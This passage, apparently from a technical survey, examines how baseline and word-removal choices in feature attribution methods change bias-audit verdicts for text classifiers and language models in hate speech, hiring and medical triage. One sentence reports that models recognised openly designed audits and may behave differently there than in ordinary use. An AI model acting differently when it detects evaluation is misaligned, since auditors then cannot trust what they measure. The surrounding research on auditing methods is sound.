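The study used SHAP and LIME with default settings, so SHAP masked words and LIME deleted them. If we apply the +0.05 rule from the invented example to the published averages, SHAP flags 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and group, and LIME flags 2. The verdicts differ in eight cases. We can't tell from the study how much of this difference comes from the removal method, because SHAP and LIME also calculate their scores differently.

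Balkır and colleagues compared the attributions with the classifiers' errors on harmless sentences, such as "We are a group of Muslims". They also calculated two scores of their own for each identity term. *Necessity* is roughly how often the prediction changes when the term changes, and their version of *sufficiency* is how often the prediction survives when other words change. Each classifier in the table has the name of its training dataset, and the scores are for "Muslims":

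| Classifier | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |

The first two classifiers have almost the same SHAP value, but one flags more than three times as many harmless sentences as the other. LIME gives the third classifier a score near zero, even though it flags 78 per cent of the harmless sentences. Sufficiency tracks the errors better, because a classifier whose output stays the same whatever words surround "Muslims" will also flag harmless sentences that contain it.

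Balkır and colleagues calculated necessity and sufficiency by replacing words with text from a language model. When they repeated the calculation with mask tokens, the values changed but the general trends held. This is some evidence that a comparison between classifiers can survive a change of removal method even when a fixed threshold would not. The test covered one type of model and two groups.

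### Hiring and medical audits

There is even less evidence from hiring and medicine. Published audits in these fields mostly measure how a model's decisions change when identity words are changed, without calculating attributions or varying what replaces a missing word. No one has measured how often changing only the baseline would reverse a bias verdict on a CV or a patient record.

The audits show that the choice of edit matters. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on emergency triage, where patients receive a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They paired 9,346 patient records with versions that changed the patient's gender and first name. They left out 22 records, such as those about pregnancy, where a swap would make no medical sense.

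Their measure of direction divides the number of pairs in which the female version got the less urgent level by the number in which the male version did. A ratio of 1 means no preference. For two models they also changed the gender while keeping the name:

| Change to the record | Gemini-3-Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap name and gender | 1.34 | 2.15 |
| Swap gender only | 1.00 | 1.57 |
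| Remove name, gender and age from both versions | 1.22 | 1.00 |

Gemini would pass an audit for bias against women if the auditor swapped only the gender, but would fail if the auditor also swapped the name. DeepSeek fails both tests. Gemini's figure of 1.22 is imprecise because only 0.5 per cent of pairs (about 47) got different levels after the removal.

Young and Matthews also report how often the two versions got different levels at all. With name and gender swapped, this *flip rate* ranged from 9.9 to 43.8 per cent, and they treat anything above 5 per cent as more than random variation. But the removal condition gives reason to doubt that threshold. By their description, the two versions of a record should be identical once name, gender and age are gone, so any remaining flips must be random:

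| Model | Flip rate after the swap | Flip rate after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

For the last three models, the flip rate is therefore weak evidence that gender matters. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 is better evidence, since random variation should favour neither sex. The comparison is imperfect because a record without an age may be harder to rate than a complete one, and so produce more random variation. Young and Matthews measured variation between repeat runs on identical records only for Gemini, where 0.4 per cent of levels changed.

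Removing demographic details can also remove medical information. After the removal, agreement with human triage (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.598 to 0.584 for Gemini, but from 0.436 to 0.208 for Nemotron. When Young and Matthews removed name and gender but kept age, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 instead of 1.00, so the result depended on what else they removed.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, account for random variation by sampling many answers to each version of a prompt. They replace each token with its nearest neighbours among the embeddings and test whether the new answers differ from the original ones more than repeated answers to the original prompt differ from each other. In one example, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person involved. However, the nearest neighbour of a woman's name may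 be another woman's name, in which case the score measures sensitivity to that particular name rather than to gender.

An audit can add a mention of a demographic group to a text instead of removing one. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit by Hanna and colleagues in which demographic prefixes changed 20.3 per cent of six models' answers to medical exam questions. An irrelevant prefix might change some answers too, so interpreting the figure requires a control prefix of the same length. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains gender-swapped and gender-removed versions of clinical texts, which lets researchers compare the two edits on the same material. A language model made the edits, so researchers need to check them for other changes.

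In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, although their method did detect biases that they had planted. When the models compared otherwise identical applications side by side, they returned a tie whether the applicants differed in race or in a hobby. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect the researchers measured.

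The models also recognised openly designed audits nearly every time, so their decisions in those audits may differ from those in ordinary use. The answer options also affect the verdict. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes conflicting audits of a decision model called Jev. One swapped pronouns in questions about occupations and reported gendered shifts. Another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios and 1,012 bias questions, and traced this to the model's preference for the first option and its frequent choice of a "don't know" answer.

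### Bias that remains without the identity term

Removing or swapping identity terms tests only the words on the auditor's list. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) looked for the source of racial bias in a hate-speech classifier. After excluding known toxic words, it found that the highest-ranked tokens in misclassified texts included full stops, "you", "@" and "&". Masking these tokens changed many more predictions than masking random ones. An audit limited to the names of racial groups would not have tested these tokens.

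The same problem affects CVs with the names removed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine models on 620 invented CVs and found that they could still infer applicants' sociocultural background. The models succeeded every time when the cues were prominent, and their results differed only when the cues were faint. A small change in score after deleting a name may therefore mean that the model got the same information from elsewhere in the CV.

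Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, try to avoid the word list altogether by changing the model's internal representation of a concept such as gender. They first make explicit gender words in the text neutral or delete them, then adjust the internal vector $h$:

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

The vector $v$ is the direction that represents gender in the model, $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one, and $\rho$ is how far $h$ already lies along that direction. The subtraction moves the text to a neutral point, and $\lambda$ then moves it towards one gender or the other. In four simulated tasks, including credit scoring and college admissions, this method consistently showed that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even where ordinary text swaps suggested little or no bias.

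The neutral point is also a baseline, and the model may never produce the adjusted vectors from real text. Cyberey and colleagues limit this risk by scaling $\lambda$ to the range they observed on a separate set of texts. They also report that the adjustment has little effect on other information relevant to the task. A different kind of text edit revealed bias that the ordinary swap had missed, which makes it less likely that the internal adjustment created the bias.

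## Remedies that choose a more natural replacement

An auditor can swap one name for another and still have an ordinary sentence, but most words, such as "clearly" or "dull", have no obvious counterpart. Several remedies make the altered input more like real text without changing the audited model, so that the model's reaction to strange input contributes less to the word's score.

### Averaging over likely words

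Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, describe a classifier that scored "It's also, clearly, great fun." at 0.979 for "positive". Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the score to 0.890, but replacing it with "a" lowered it only to 0.977. The comma hardly matters, so most of the first drop came from the padding.

Their remedy, *input marginalisation*, tries many replacements and averages the results:

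1. Mask the word and have BERT calculate how probable each word in its vocabulary is at that position.
2. Insert each candidate into the text and run the audited model on it.
3. Average the model's scores, weighting each by the candidate's probability.
4. Convert the original score and the average to log odds, $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$, and subtract.

Only BERT processes the mask token, while the audited model always gets a complete text. This is conditional sampling applied to one word.

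Suppose a classifier gives the three-word review "A good film" a score of 0.90, and BERT proposes three words for the middle position:

| Candidate | BERT's probability | Classifier's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| short | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| bad | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The average is 0.65, so "good" raises the probability by 0.25. In log odds, its attribution is 3.17 − 0.89 = 2.28. The method suits an auditor who wants to know how much a word adds to what the rest of the text already implies.

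BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, so Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001. This leaves an average of 791 candidates per word, and the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. A cutoff of 0.001 leaves 33 candidates and a correlation of 0.993. For a 20-word sentence, the lower cutoff requires about 15,800 runs of the model and the higher one about 660, compared with 20 for deletion.

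The main evidence comes from SST-2, where Kim and colleagues replaced each sentence's highest-ranked words with BERT's suggestions. They used the area under the curve to measure how quickly the classifier's probability fell (lower is better). The average over 700 sentences was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for padding. Input marginalisation also gave smaller scores to words that people had labelled neutral, averaging 0.053 compared with 0.175 for padding.

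The scores depend on the language model that supplies the replacement words. In one review, "film" scored 0.256 and "movie" 0.631. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, which made such words easier to predict, their scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321.

### When natural replacements help

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced these results but argued that the test favoured input marginalisation, because both used BERT to replace words. They added deletion to the comparison and ran the test both ways (lower is better):

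| Dataset | How the test alters words | Input marginalisation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT's suggestions | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | BERT's suggestions | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores better when the test alters words the same way the method does. For a less biased comparison, Pham and colleagues removed the words each method ranked highest from the SST-2 data, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy. Deletion did significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference.

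They give two reasons why natural replacements didn't help. The first is that deleting a single word does little damage. Deleting a word lowered accuracy on SST sentences by 3.5 points, compared with 2.2 when BERT replaced it.

The second is that BERT often restores the word that the auditor removed. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", it gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the average is almost the same as the original score and the word's attribution is close to zero regardless of how the classifier works. In the three-word example, if BERT gave "good" a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two words 0.01, the attribution of "good" would fall from 2.28 to 0.17. On SST, BERT's top suggestion was the original word about half the time. Scores for such words stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer.

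A score of zero can be defended as a measure of what "stepping" adds once "stone" is there, which is almost nothing, but it would be wrong as a measure of whether the classifier used "stepping". Excluding the original word doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining candidates, such as "rolling" and "casting", make an odd sentence. Replacing the whole phrase would work better. Kim and colleagues' formula allows this, but 33 candidates for each of just two words would require 1,089 runs.

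Natural replacements are more useful when a method removes many words at once. LIME's altered texts lack about half their words, and accuracy on them was 16.4 points lower on SST and 25.7 points lower on e-SNLI. When Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's top suggestions, LIME's rankings became slightly but consistently better in the retraining tests, but they did not match the words that people had marked as important any more closely.

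*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) applies a similar idea to models that predict the next token. It replaces a random 30 per cent of the prompt with words proposed by RoBERTa and measures how the probability of the model's original next token changes. It raises the scores of the replaced words if the probability falls and lowers them if it rises, then repeats with another random selection. It stops when the original token remains among the model's top three predictions without the 70 per cent of words ranked least important.

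The method beat seven others in 17 of 18 comparisons on GPT and OPT models, with scores averaged by task and by model. But natural replacements do not seem to explain its success. When Zhao and Shan used random words instead, comprehensiveness was higher for all six models and sufficiency was better for four. The main advantage of using RoBERTa was speed. It took 108 to 364 steps on average, while random words took more than 3,000. However, the faithfulness tests zeroed parts of the embeddings, so they may not have measured any benefit of natural text.

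### Averaging over many baselines

*Expected gradients*, from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, is a version of integrated gradients that uses real examples from a dataset $D$ as baselines and averages over them:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

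Each draw samples an example $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ on the straight line from it to the input, and computes one gradient there. Two hundred draws therefore require about as much computation as ordinary integrated gradients with 200 steps.

The attributions sum to the input's score minus the average score over the dataset, so the method is suited to explaining why a text scored differently from a typical one. With two labels and a balanced dataset, that average is usually close to the neutral value of 0.5.

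Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 benchmarks using synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17, mostly by a few per cent. None of the benchmarks used text. With text, the auditor has to pad or cut the sampled texts to the right length, and the method compares each word with whatever is at the same position in another text. The endpoints are real, but the point halfway between "dull" and "the" still doesn't correspond to any word.

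Gradient SHAP, which is closely related to expected gradients, also samples points between the input and a set of baselines. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested Gradient SHAP on six autoregressive models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. On average, it was about as faithful as integrated gradients on one task and less faithful on the other two. This is only indirect evidence about expected gradients, because the result depends on which baselines the auditor samples.

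A newer method, *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), defines the baseline by the model's output instead of its input. It starts from the real input and changes it gradually until the model gives every label about the same probability. On six image models, this clearly improved one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on the others. Text auditors should be careful with this approach, because a review containing both strong praise and strong criticism can also get equal probabilities for "positive" and "negative" without being uninformative.

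### Altering one word at a time

Ordinary integrated gradients moves every word away from its baseline at once, so the path passes through intermediate inputs that may mean something quite different from the original text. Enguehard's *sequential integrated gradients* computes the attribution for one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. For each word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the original text with that word replaced by a mask token, and only that word's embedding changes along the path.

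This takes more computation because each word needs its own path. An average SST-2 sentence has about 25 words, so 50 steps per word require 1,250 gradients instead of 50. Scoring 2,000 longer film reviews for BERT took about five days on one graphics processor. Enguehard recommends fewer steps for long texts. With 10 steps on SST-2, comprehensiveness for BERT was 0.373, compared with 0.352 for ordinary integrated gradients using the same amount of computation.

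With the mask token, the sequential method had higher comprehensiveness than the ordinary one in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. But the formula gives reason to doubt that the extra computation is worthwhile. Enguehard notes that the attributions of a word's embedding dimensions add up to

$$\sum_j \phi_{ij} = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is occlusion with a mask token. The method then rescales all scores by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking, so with enough steps it ranks words exactly as occlusion does. Occlusion needs only 25 extra runs for the same sentence. Both methods handle repeated evidence poorly.

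Ghasemi Madani and colleagues found that the sequential method was less faithful than ordinary integrated gradients on two of three tasks, and less faithful than occlusion on all three. Since the sequential method and occlusion should agree, the gap probably comes from different baselines, too few steps or a different way of combining the embedding dimensions. An auditor who only needs word scores can use occlusion. The sequential method is useful for finding which dimensions of a word's embedding mattered.

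Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' own method adds random noise to one word's embedding at a time, instead of replacing the word, and records how far the probability of the model's prediction falls. They set the strength of the noise so that no single noisy word changes the prediction. The method had the highest average faithfulness on all three tasks. However, the faithfulness tests randomly zeroed parts of the embeddings, which is closer to adding noise than to deleting words and may have favoured the method.

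### Choosing replacements by hand

When an audit uses a fixed prompt with a few blanks, a person can choose every replacement. Captum supports this with templates. Miglani and colleagues use a template with five blanks (name, city, state, occupation and pronoun) for a prompt about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast. One set of replacements is "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her".

Each replacement is natural on its own, but a combination of them may not be. Calculating Shapley values can require any mixture of original and replacement words, and five blanks allow 32 mixtures. Only eight of these match the name with the pronoun and the city with the state. The other 24 contain mismatches such as "Sarah" with "His" or "Palm Coast, WA". Captum lets the auditor group related blanks so they always change together, which leaves three groups and eight combinations, all coherent.

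Grouping also changes what the scores mean. Scored separately, "Dave" got +0.47 for the hobby "golfing" and "His" got +0.22. An auditor studying how the model treats men and women needs a score for the two words together, which may not equal the sum of their separate scores.

Hand-chosen replacements suit questions about a specific contrast, such as whether a hiring model treats two groups differently. They need few runs and no second model, but writing them by hand is impractical for thousands of different texts. The auditor's choices also determine what is being compared, because replacing "Dave" with "Sarah" may change the implied age or social class as well as the gender. Sampling from a list of names reduces the influence of any one name, but the auditor still has to choose the list.

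### Rewriting the words ranked important

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use a language model to rewrite text in a test of attribution methods. They fine-tuned three such editors, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J-6B, by masking 5 to 50 per cent of a text's tokens and training the model to restore the original from the masked version and its label. The test then works as follows:

1. The audited model labels a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens that favoured this label over the runner-up.
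2. The top 10 per cent of tokens are masked, and the editor rewrites the text to fit the runner-up label.
3. If the audited model's prediction changes, the test stops. Otherwise it masks another 10 per cent and tries again, up to 50 per cent.

An attribution method counts as more faithful if the editor needs to change fewer tokens. Each text can require five rewrites per attribution method, which takes a lot of computation for long documents.

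To check that the rewrites were natural, they applied the likelihood threshold that about 1 per cent of original texts exceed. On SST-2, with the instruction-following version of Gemma-2b, rewrites exceeded it far less often than other altered texts did: 0.7 to 2.6 per cent of the time for the two Pythia editors and 5.2 to 10.9 per cent for GPT-J. The results on AG News were similar. The ranges cover six attribution methods, in per cent:

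| Replacement | Instruction-following version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.5–5.0 | 1.4–4.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 4.9–6.9 | 1.3–3.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4.9–7.8 | 0.9–2.0 |
| Deletion | 11.5–74.9 | 1.9–8.8 |
| Unknown token | 98.0–99.9 | 0.9–3.8 |
| Mask token | 85.7–98.2 | 0.5–5.2 |
| Hiding from attention | 50.8–79.1 | 0.6–5.1 |

Rewriting is clearly the most natural option for the instruction-following version. It has no clear advantage for the fine-tuned version, whose likelihoods may no longer reliably indicate when text is strange.

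For the fine-tuned version, all seven ways of replacing tokens also ranked the attribution methods similarly. The rankings depended heavily on the replacement method only for the instruction-following version, and even there the three editors agreed with one another. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the disagreement among replacement methods to out-of-distribution inputs. The editors' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three were trained on the same task and edit toward the same label, so they could share an error.

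The choice of audited model also changed which attribution methods looked good. On SST-2, the Pythia-1.4B editor had to replace an average of 33.5 per cent of tokens to change the fine-tuned version's prediction when tokens were selected by gradient size, compared with 44.6 per cent when they were selected at random. Texts whose prediction never changed counted as 50 per cent. Integrated gradients did no better than random selection for this version, but it used only five steps, far fewer than usual. For the instruction-following version, the best method on SST-2 was occlusion with zero vectors, at 40.8 per cent compared with 44.8 for random selection. On AG News, no method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-following version.

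### What the rewriting model adds

An editor that aims for the opposite label deliberately adds new evidence, so a changed prediction doesn't show that the model used the original words. On SST-2, the Pythia-1.4B editor changed 22.5 per cent of the fine-tuned version's predictions even when the masked tokens were chosen at random, compared with 67.5 per cent when they were chosen by gradient size. Attribution methods can still be compared this way, since every method gets the same editor. The test is suited to finding which words someone could rewrite to change a decision.

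Fluent rewrites can also fail to change the prediction. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of rewriting texts to change a BERT classifier's output. Large language models wrote the most natural texts but often left the output unchanged. Older methods that use the classifier's gradients to substitute words were better at changing it. An auditor who discards rewrites that leave the output unchanged may therefore keep mainly the less natural ones.

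The replacement model's own biases can also affect a verdict. Suppose a hiring model scores a reference letter 0.70 with "he" and 0.60 with "she". If the replacement model gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in that sentence, the average score is 0.69. Subtracting this average from each score gives "he" an attribution of +0.01 and "she" −0.09. A replacement model with no preference would give +0.05 and −0.05. An auditor who flags any attribution of at least 0.05 in size would clear "he" in the first case and flag it in the second, although the hiring model is the same. Swapping the pronoun and comparing the two scores directly gives a difference of 0.10 in both cases, so a swap is the better choice for an audit of unequal treatment.

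A text can also be fluent but unusual for the audited model, for instance because it describes something that the model's training data rarely covered. GPT-J was the largest of the three editors, yet up to 10.9 per cent of its SST-2 rewrites exceeded the threshold. Auditors can partly address this by measuring likelihood with the audited model instead of the editor, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did, and by repeating the audit with an editor from a different model family.

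A better replacement model may not make the test more reliable. *GRAIL* (2026), which studies explanations for time series, warns that a more powerful generator can raise measured faithfulness while blurring the distinction between realistic and unrealistic replacements that the test relies on. Its generator's predictions were poorly calibrated for the kinds of data on which the attributions scored best. *GRAIL* therefore recommends testing the generator directly. For text, an auditor could hide words in real documents and check whether words that the replacement model gives a 20 per cent probability are correct about 20 per cent of the time.

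## Remedies that adapt the model or correct its outputs

A more natural replacement makes the altered input more like the text the model was trained on. Other remedies train the model on altered inputs until they are no longer out of distribution, or leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs on those inputs. With any of these remedies, the auditor has to ask whether the results still describe the model that people use.

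### Retraining after removal

The oldest of these remedies comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their test is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", and they designed it for images:

1. Score every feature of every training and test example with an attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, for example half, with an uninformative value.
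3. Train a new model on the altered training data and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat for other shares and other attribution methods, with five training runs each.

If the retrained model is less accurate, the attribution method has found features that predict the label. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain the drop, because the model was retrained on the altered data. On artificial data, accuracy stayed level until informative features were removed.

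The result is harder to interpret when performance does not fall after retraining, because the removed features may be useless or other features may carry the same information. If most negative reviews contain both "awful" and "dreadful", a model retrained without "awful" will use "dreadful" and perform just as well. Madsen and colleagues describe a recursive version for text that addresses this problem by recalculating the attributions after each round of removal. Once "awful" is gone, the retrained model relies on "dreadful", so "dreadful" ranks highly in the new attributions and the next round removes it.

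ROAR takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three runs each, which meant training 120 networks. That much computation ruled out using ImageNet, a large image collection. The auditor also has to compute attributions for the whole training set, not just the test set.

The pattern of masked words can also reveal the label. If an attribution method ranks late words highest in positive reviews and early words highest in negative ones, the retrained model can tell the classes apart from the mask positions alone. Its accuracy then stays high, which makes the method look worse than it is. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores also have a persistent bias related to how blurred an attribution map is, a problem specific to images.

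The biggest difficulty with using ROAR in an audit is that it never tests the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the results come from a series of retrained models, so they reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original model uses. Suppose a hiring classifier uses only the applicant's name, and an attribution method correctly identifies the name as the only important feature. A model retrained without names may learn to use addresses and be just as accurate, in which case ROAR would give the correct attribution a low score.

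### Training on altered inputs beforehand

*Counterfactual Training*, which Hase and colleagues proposed in 2021, adapts the model once, before any explanation is generated. Each text in a training batch appears twice, once complete and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens, and both copies have the same label. Because the tokens are chosen at random, the pattern of missing tokens can't reveal the label.

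The results are for BERT, so they are of historical interest only for current large models. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The training also changed which explanations looked faithful, as shown by sufficiency scores on SNLI (in percentage points, lower is better). Anchors searches for a small set of words that almost always preserves the prediction.

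| Attribution method | Ordinary BERT | After Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |

Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary models and loses to it on the adapted ones, and both gaps are larger than the margins of error. An auditor choosing between the two methods would therefore pick a different one depending on which models were tested. The experiment doesn't show which choice is right for the ordinary models, because the adapted models may actually work differently.

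It helps to know what this kind of training teaches. A model trained on altered texts with the usual loss does best if its score for an altered text equals the probability of the label given the words that remain:

$$f^*(x_S) = P(y \mid x_S)$$

If the model's scores on complete texts are accurate probabilities, the adapted model learns to estimate the conditional average $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ directly, without a second language model to propose fillers. It has the same known weakness as conditional sampling, because it can learn to rely on a director's name when the word "superb" is missing.

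Madsen and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 so that a model could handle any amount of masking. During fine-tuning, half of each batch stays unmasked. For each text in the other half, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the tokens at random. They tested this *masked fine-tuning* on RoBERTa with 16 datasets and five training runs per setting.

Accuracy on complete texts didn't fall, although the models needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. Training on masked texts alone did reduce accuracy. On two artificial question-answering datasets, the larger RoBERTa failed to learn the task at all in up to three of five runs.

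Fully masked texts provide a simple check. Only their length is left, so a sensible model should do at least as well on them as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, and models with masked fine-tuning matched it. The statistical test for unusual internal values, described earlier, gave mostly consistent results, but it flagged some fully masked texts even for adapted models. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the test having few such texts to compare with.

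They then measured faithfulness by masking the top-ranked tenth of the tokens, recalculating the attributions, masking the next tenth, and so on. The score is the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the area for a ranking that destroys all useful information at the first step. For three methods without signs, recursive ROAR gives comparable figures:

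| Dataset and attribution method | Recursive ROAR | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, gradient | 26 | 40 |
| SST-2, gradient times input | 19 | 24 |
| SST-2, integrated gradients | 33 | 45 |
| bAbI-2, gradient | 58 | 96 |
| bAbI-2, gradient times input | 48 | 92 |
| bAbI-2, integrated gradients | 42 | 98 |

The two tests rank the methods alike on SST-2. Recursive ROAR scores the gradient well above integrated gradients on bAbI-2, one of the artificial datasets, while the other test shows no clear difference there. The tests were also run on different models, so neither result refutes the other.

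Occlusion scored 171 per cent on SST-2 with signed values, much better than all of these, but only 55 per cent with absolute values. The signed version can exceed 100 per cent because masking only the words that support a label can push the model to the opposite label. Occlusion also masks words the same way the test does, which helps its score. Madsen and colleagues claim that masked fine-tuning makes occlusion more faithful, but they didn't run the test on ordinary models because they consider it invalid there, so the claim rests on theory and on comparisons with gradient methods.

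### A copy fine-tuned only for the test

Some auditors can't change how a model was trained. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a copy of the model and using it only to evaluate explanations. The predictions and explanations still come from the original model. Unlike ROAR, F-Fidelity needs only one copy, however many attribution methods the auditor compares.

The copy trains on texts with up to a share $\beta$ of their tokens removed at random. The test then removes only a random part of the words an explanation ranks highest, and never more than the copy saw removed in training. If a text has $n$ tokens and the explanation contains $s$ of them, the part it removes is

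$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_{\text{orig}},\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_{\text{orig}}$ is the part the auditor asked for. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the auditor wants to remove half of a 50-token explanation. That would be 25 tokens, but the copy has trained with at most 10 missing, so $\alpha$ falls to 0.2 and the test removes 10. It averages the result over many random draws. The same limit applies to the words outside the explanation, so the test never asks whether a few words can stand alone, as ordinary sufficiency does.

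Zheng and colleagues created explanations with a known correct ranking by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a good explanation. A sound test should rank the less noisy versions higher. When the test removes the top-ranked features, the correlation with the true order should be −1. For one explanation method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the correlation was +0.81 with plain removal and +0.99 with ROAR, so both ranked the noisier explanations higher. With F-Fidelity it was −0.60, which has the correct sign but falls short of −1.

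On text, fine-tuning a copy of the model made almost no difference. With an LSTM on SST-2, the average correlation was −1.00 for plain removal and −0.99 for F-Fidelity, which uses the copy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was −1.00 for both. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many text models are robust to missing words and that simpler tests are preferable for them. They suggest first measuring the model's accuracy at several masking rates, and fine-tuning a copy only if accuracy falls sharply.

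That check is sensible, but the result for text doesn't show that removal is harmless in audits. Heavily corrupted explanations are easy to tell from good ones, whereas real attribution methods often differ by much less. A removal method that shifts every score by the same amount would also preserve the ranking but could still reverse a conclusion based on a threshold. The models were small classifiers, and an instruction-following model may respond differently to a mask token.

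F-Fidelity may also help auditors choose a cutoff. Zheng and colleagues prove that, if the features fall into clear tiers of influence and the explanation ranks them correctly, the score rises until the explanation reaches the size of the top tier and eventually falls as it grows further. The turning point then estimates how many words belong to the top tier. It is less certain that the words of a sentence form such tiers.

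### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged. Their 2026 method, MCal, adjusts the logits that the model returns for altered inputs. If $z$ is the list of logits for $m$ labels, the corrected list is

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ table of numbers and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. A question with four answer options requires 20 numbers in total. Suppose masking lowers the logit for "positive" by 1 in every review, so that a masked review gets 0.2 for "positive" and 1.2 for "negative". Its probability of being positive is 0.27. A corrector that adds 1 to the first logit raises this to 0.50.

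To choose the numbers, the auditor collects pairs of original and altered inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\log \operatorname{softmax}\big(Wz(x')+b\big)_{\hat y(x)}\Big]$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the label that the model predicts for the original input. The corrector learns to recover this prediction from the logits of the altered input, so training it requires no human labels.

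This objective is *convex*, meaning that no local minimum is worse than the best one, because the loss is convex in the corrected logits, which depend linearly on $W$ and $b$. An unlucky random start therefore can't trap training in a poor solution, and each run took at most five seconds. The guarantee covers the fit to the original predictions, not the quality of the attributions. The objective is a stand-in for missingness bias, which can't be optimized directly by gradient-based training because it counts predicted labels.

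The distortion usually depends on how much of the input is missing. Sridhar and colleagues therefore fit one corrector for each removal rate and apply the one whose rate is closest to the input's. For text, they used rates from 0 to 90 per cent in steps of 10.

If each corrector only adds a constant to the score, this correction shifts every word's Shapley value by the same amount, because the constants depend on how many words are missing, not which ones. The shift can change verdicts that depend on a value's sign, but not those that depend on the ranking. Likewise, in the "not good" example, switching to the mask token lowered both words' values equally but changed the sign of only one. A corrector that also rescales the logits can change the ranking.

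### What MCal achieved on text and on images

For text, Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They compared MCal with deleting words, hiding them from attention, fine-tuning the model with each token removed half the time, and two standard ways of rescaling logits. One of these, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by the same number. This can't change which label ranks first, so it was unlikely to do well on a measure that counts predicted labels.

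They report that MCal consistently reduced the bias across eight medical datasets of text, images and tables, and that it often beat alternatives that need more compute. Fine-tuning almost removed the bias for brain scans, reducing it to 0.0007, but left a bias of 0.15 to 0.17 for Llama.

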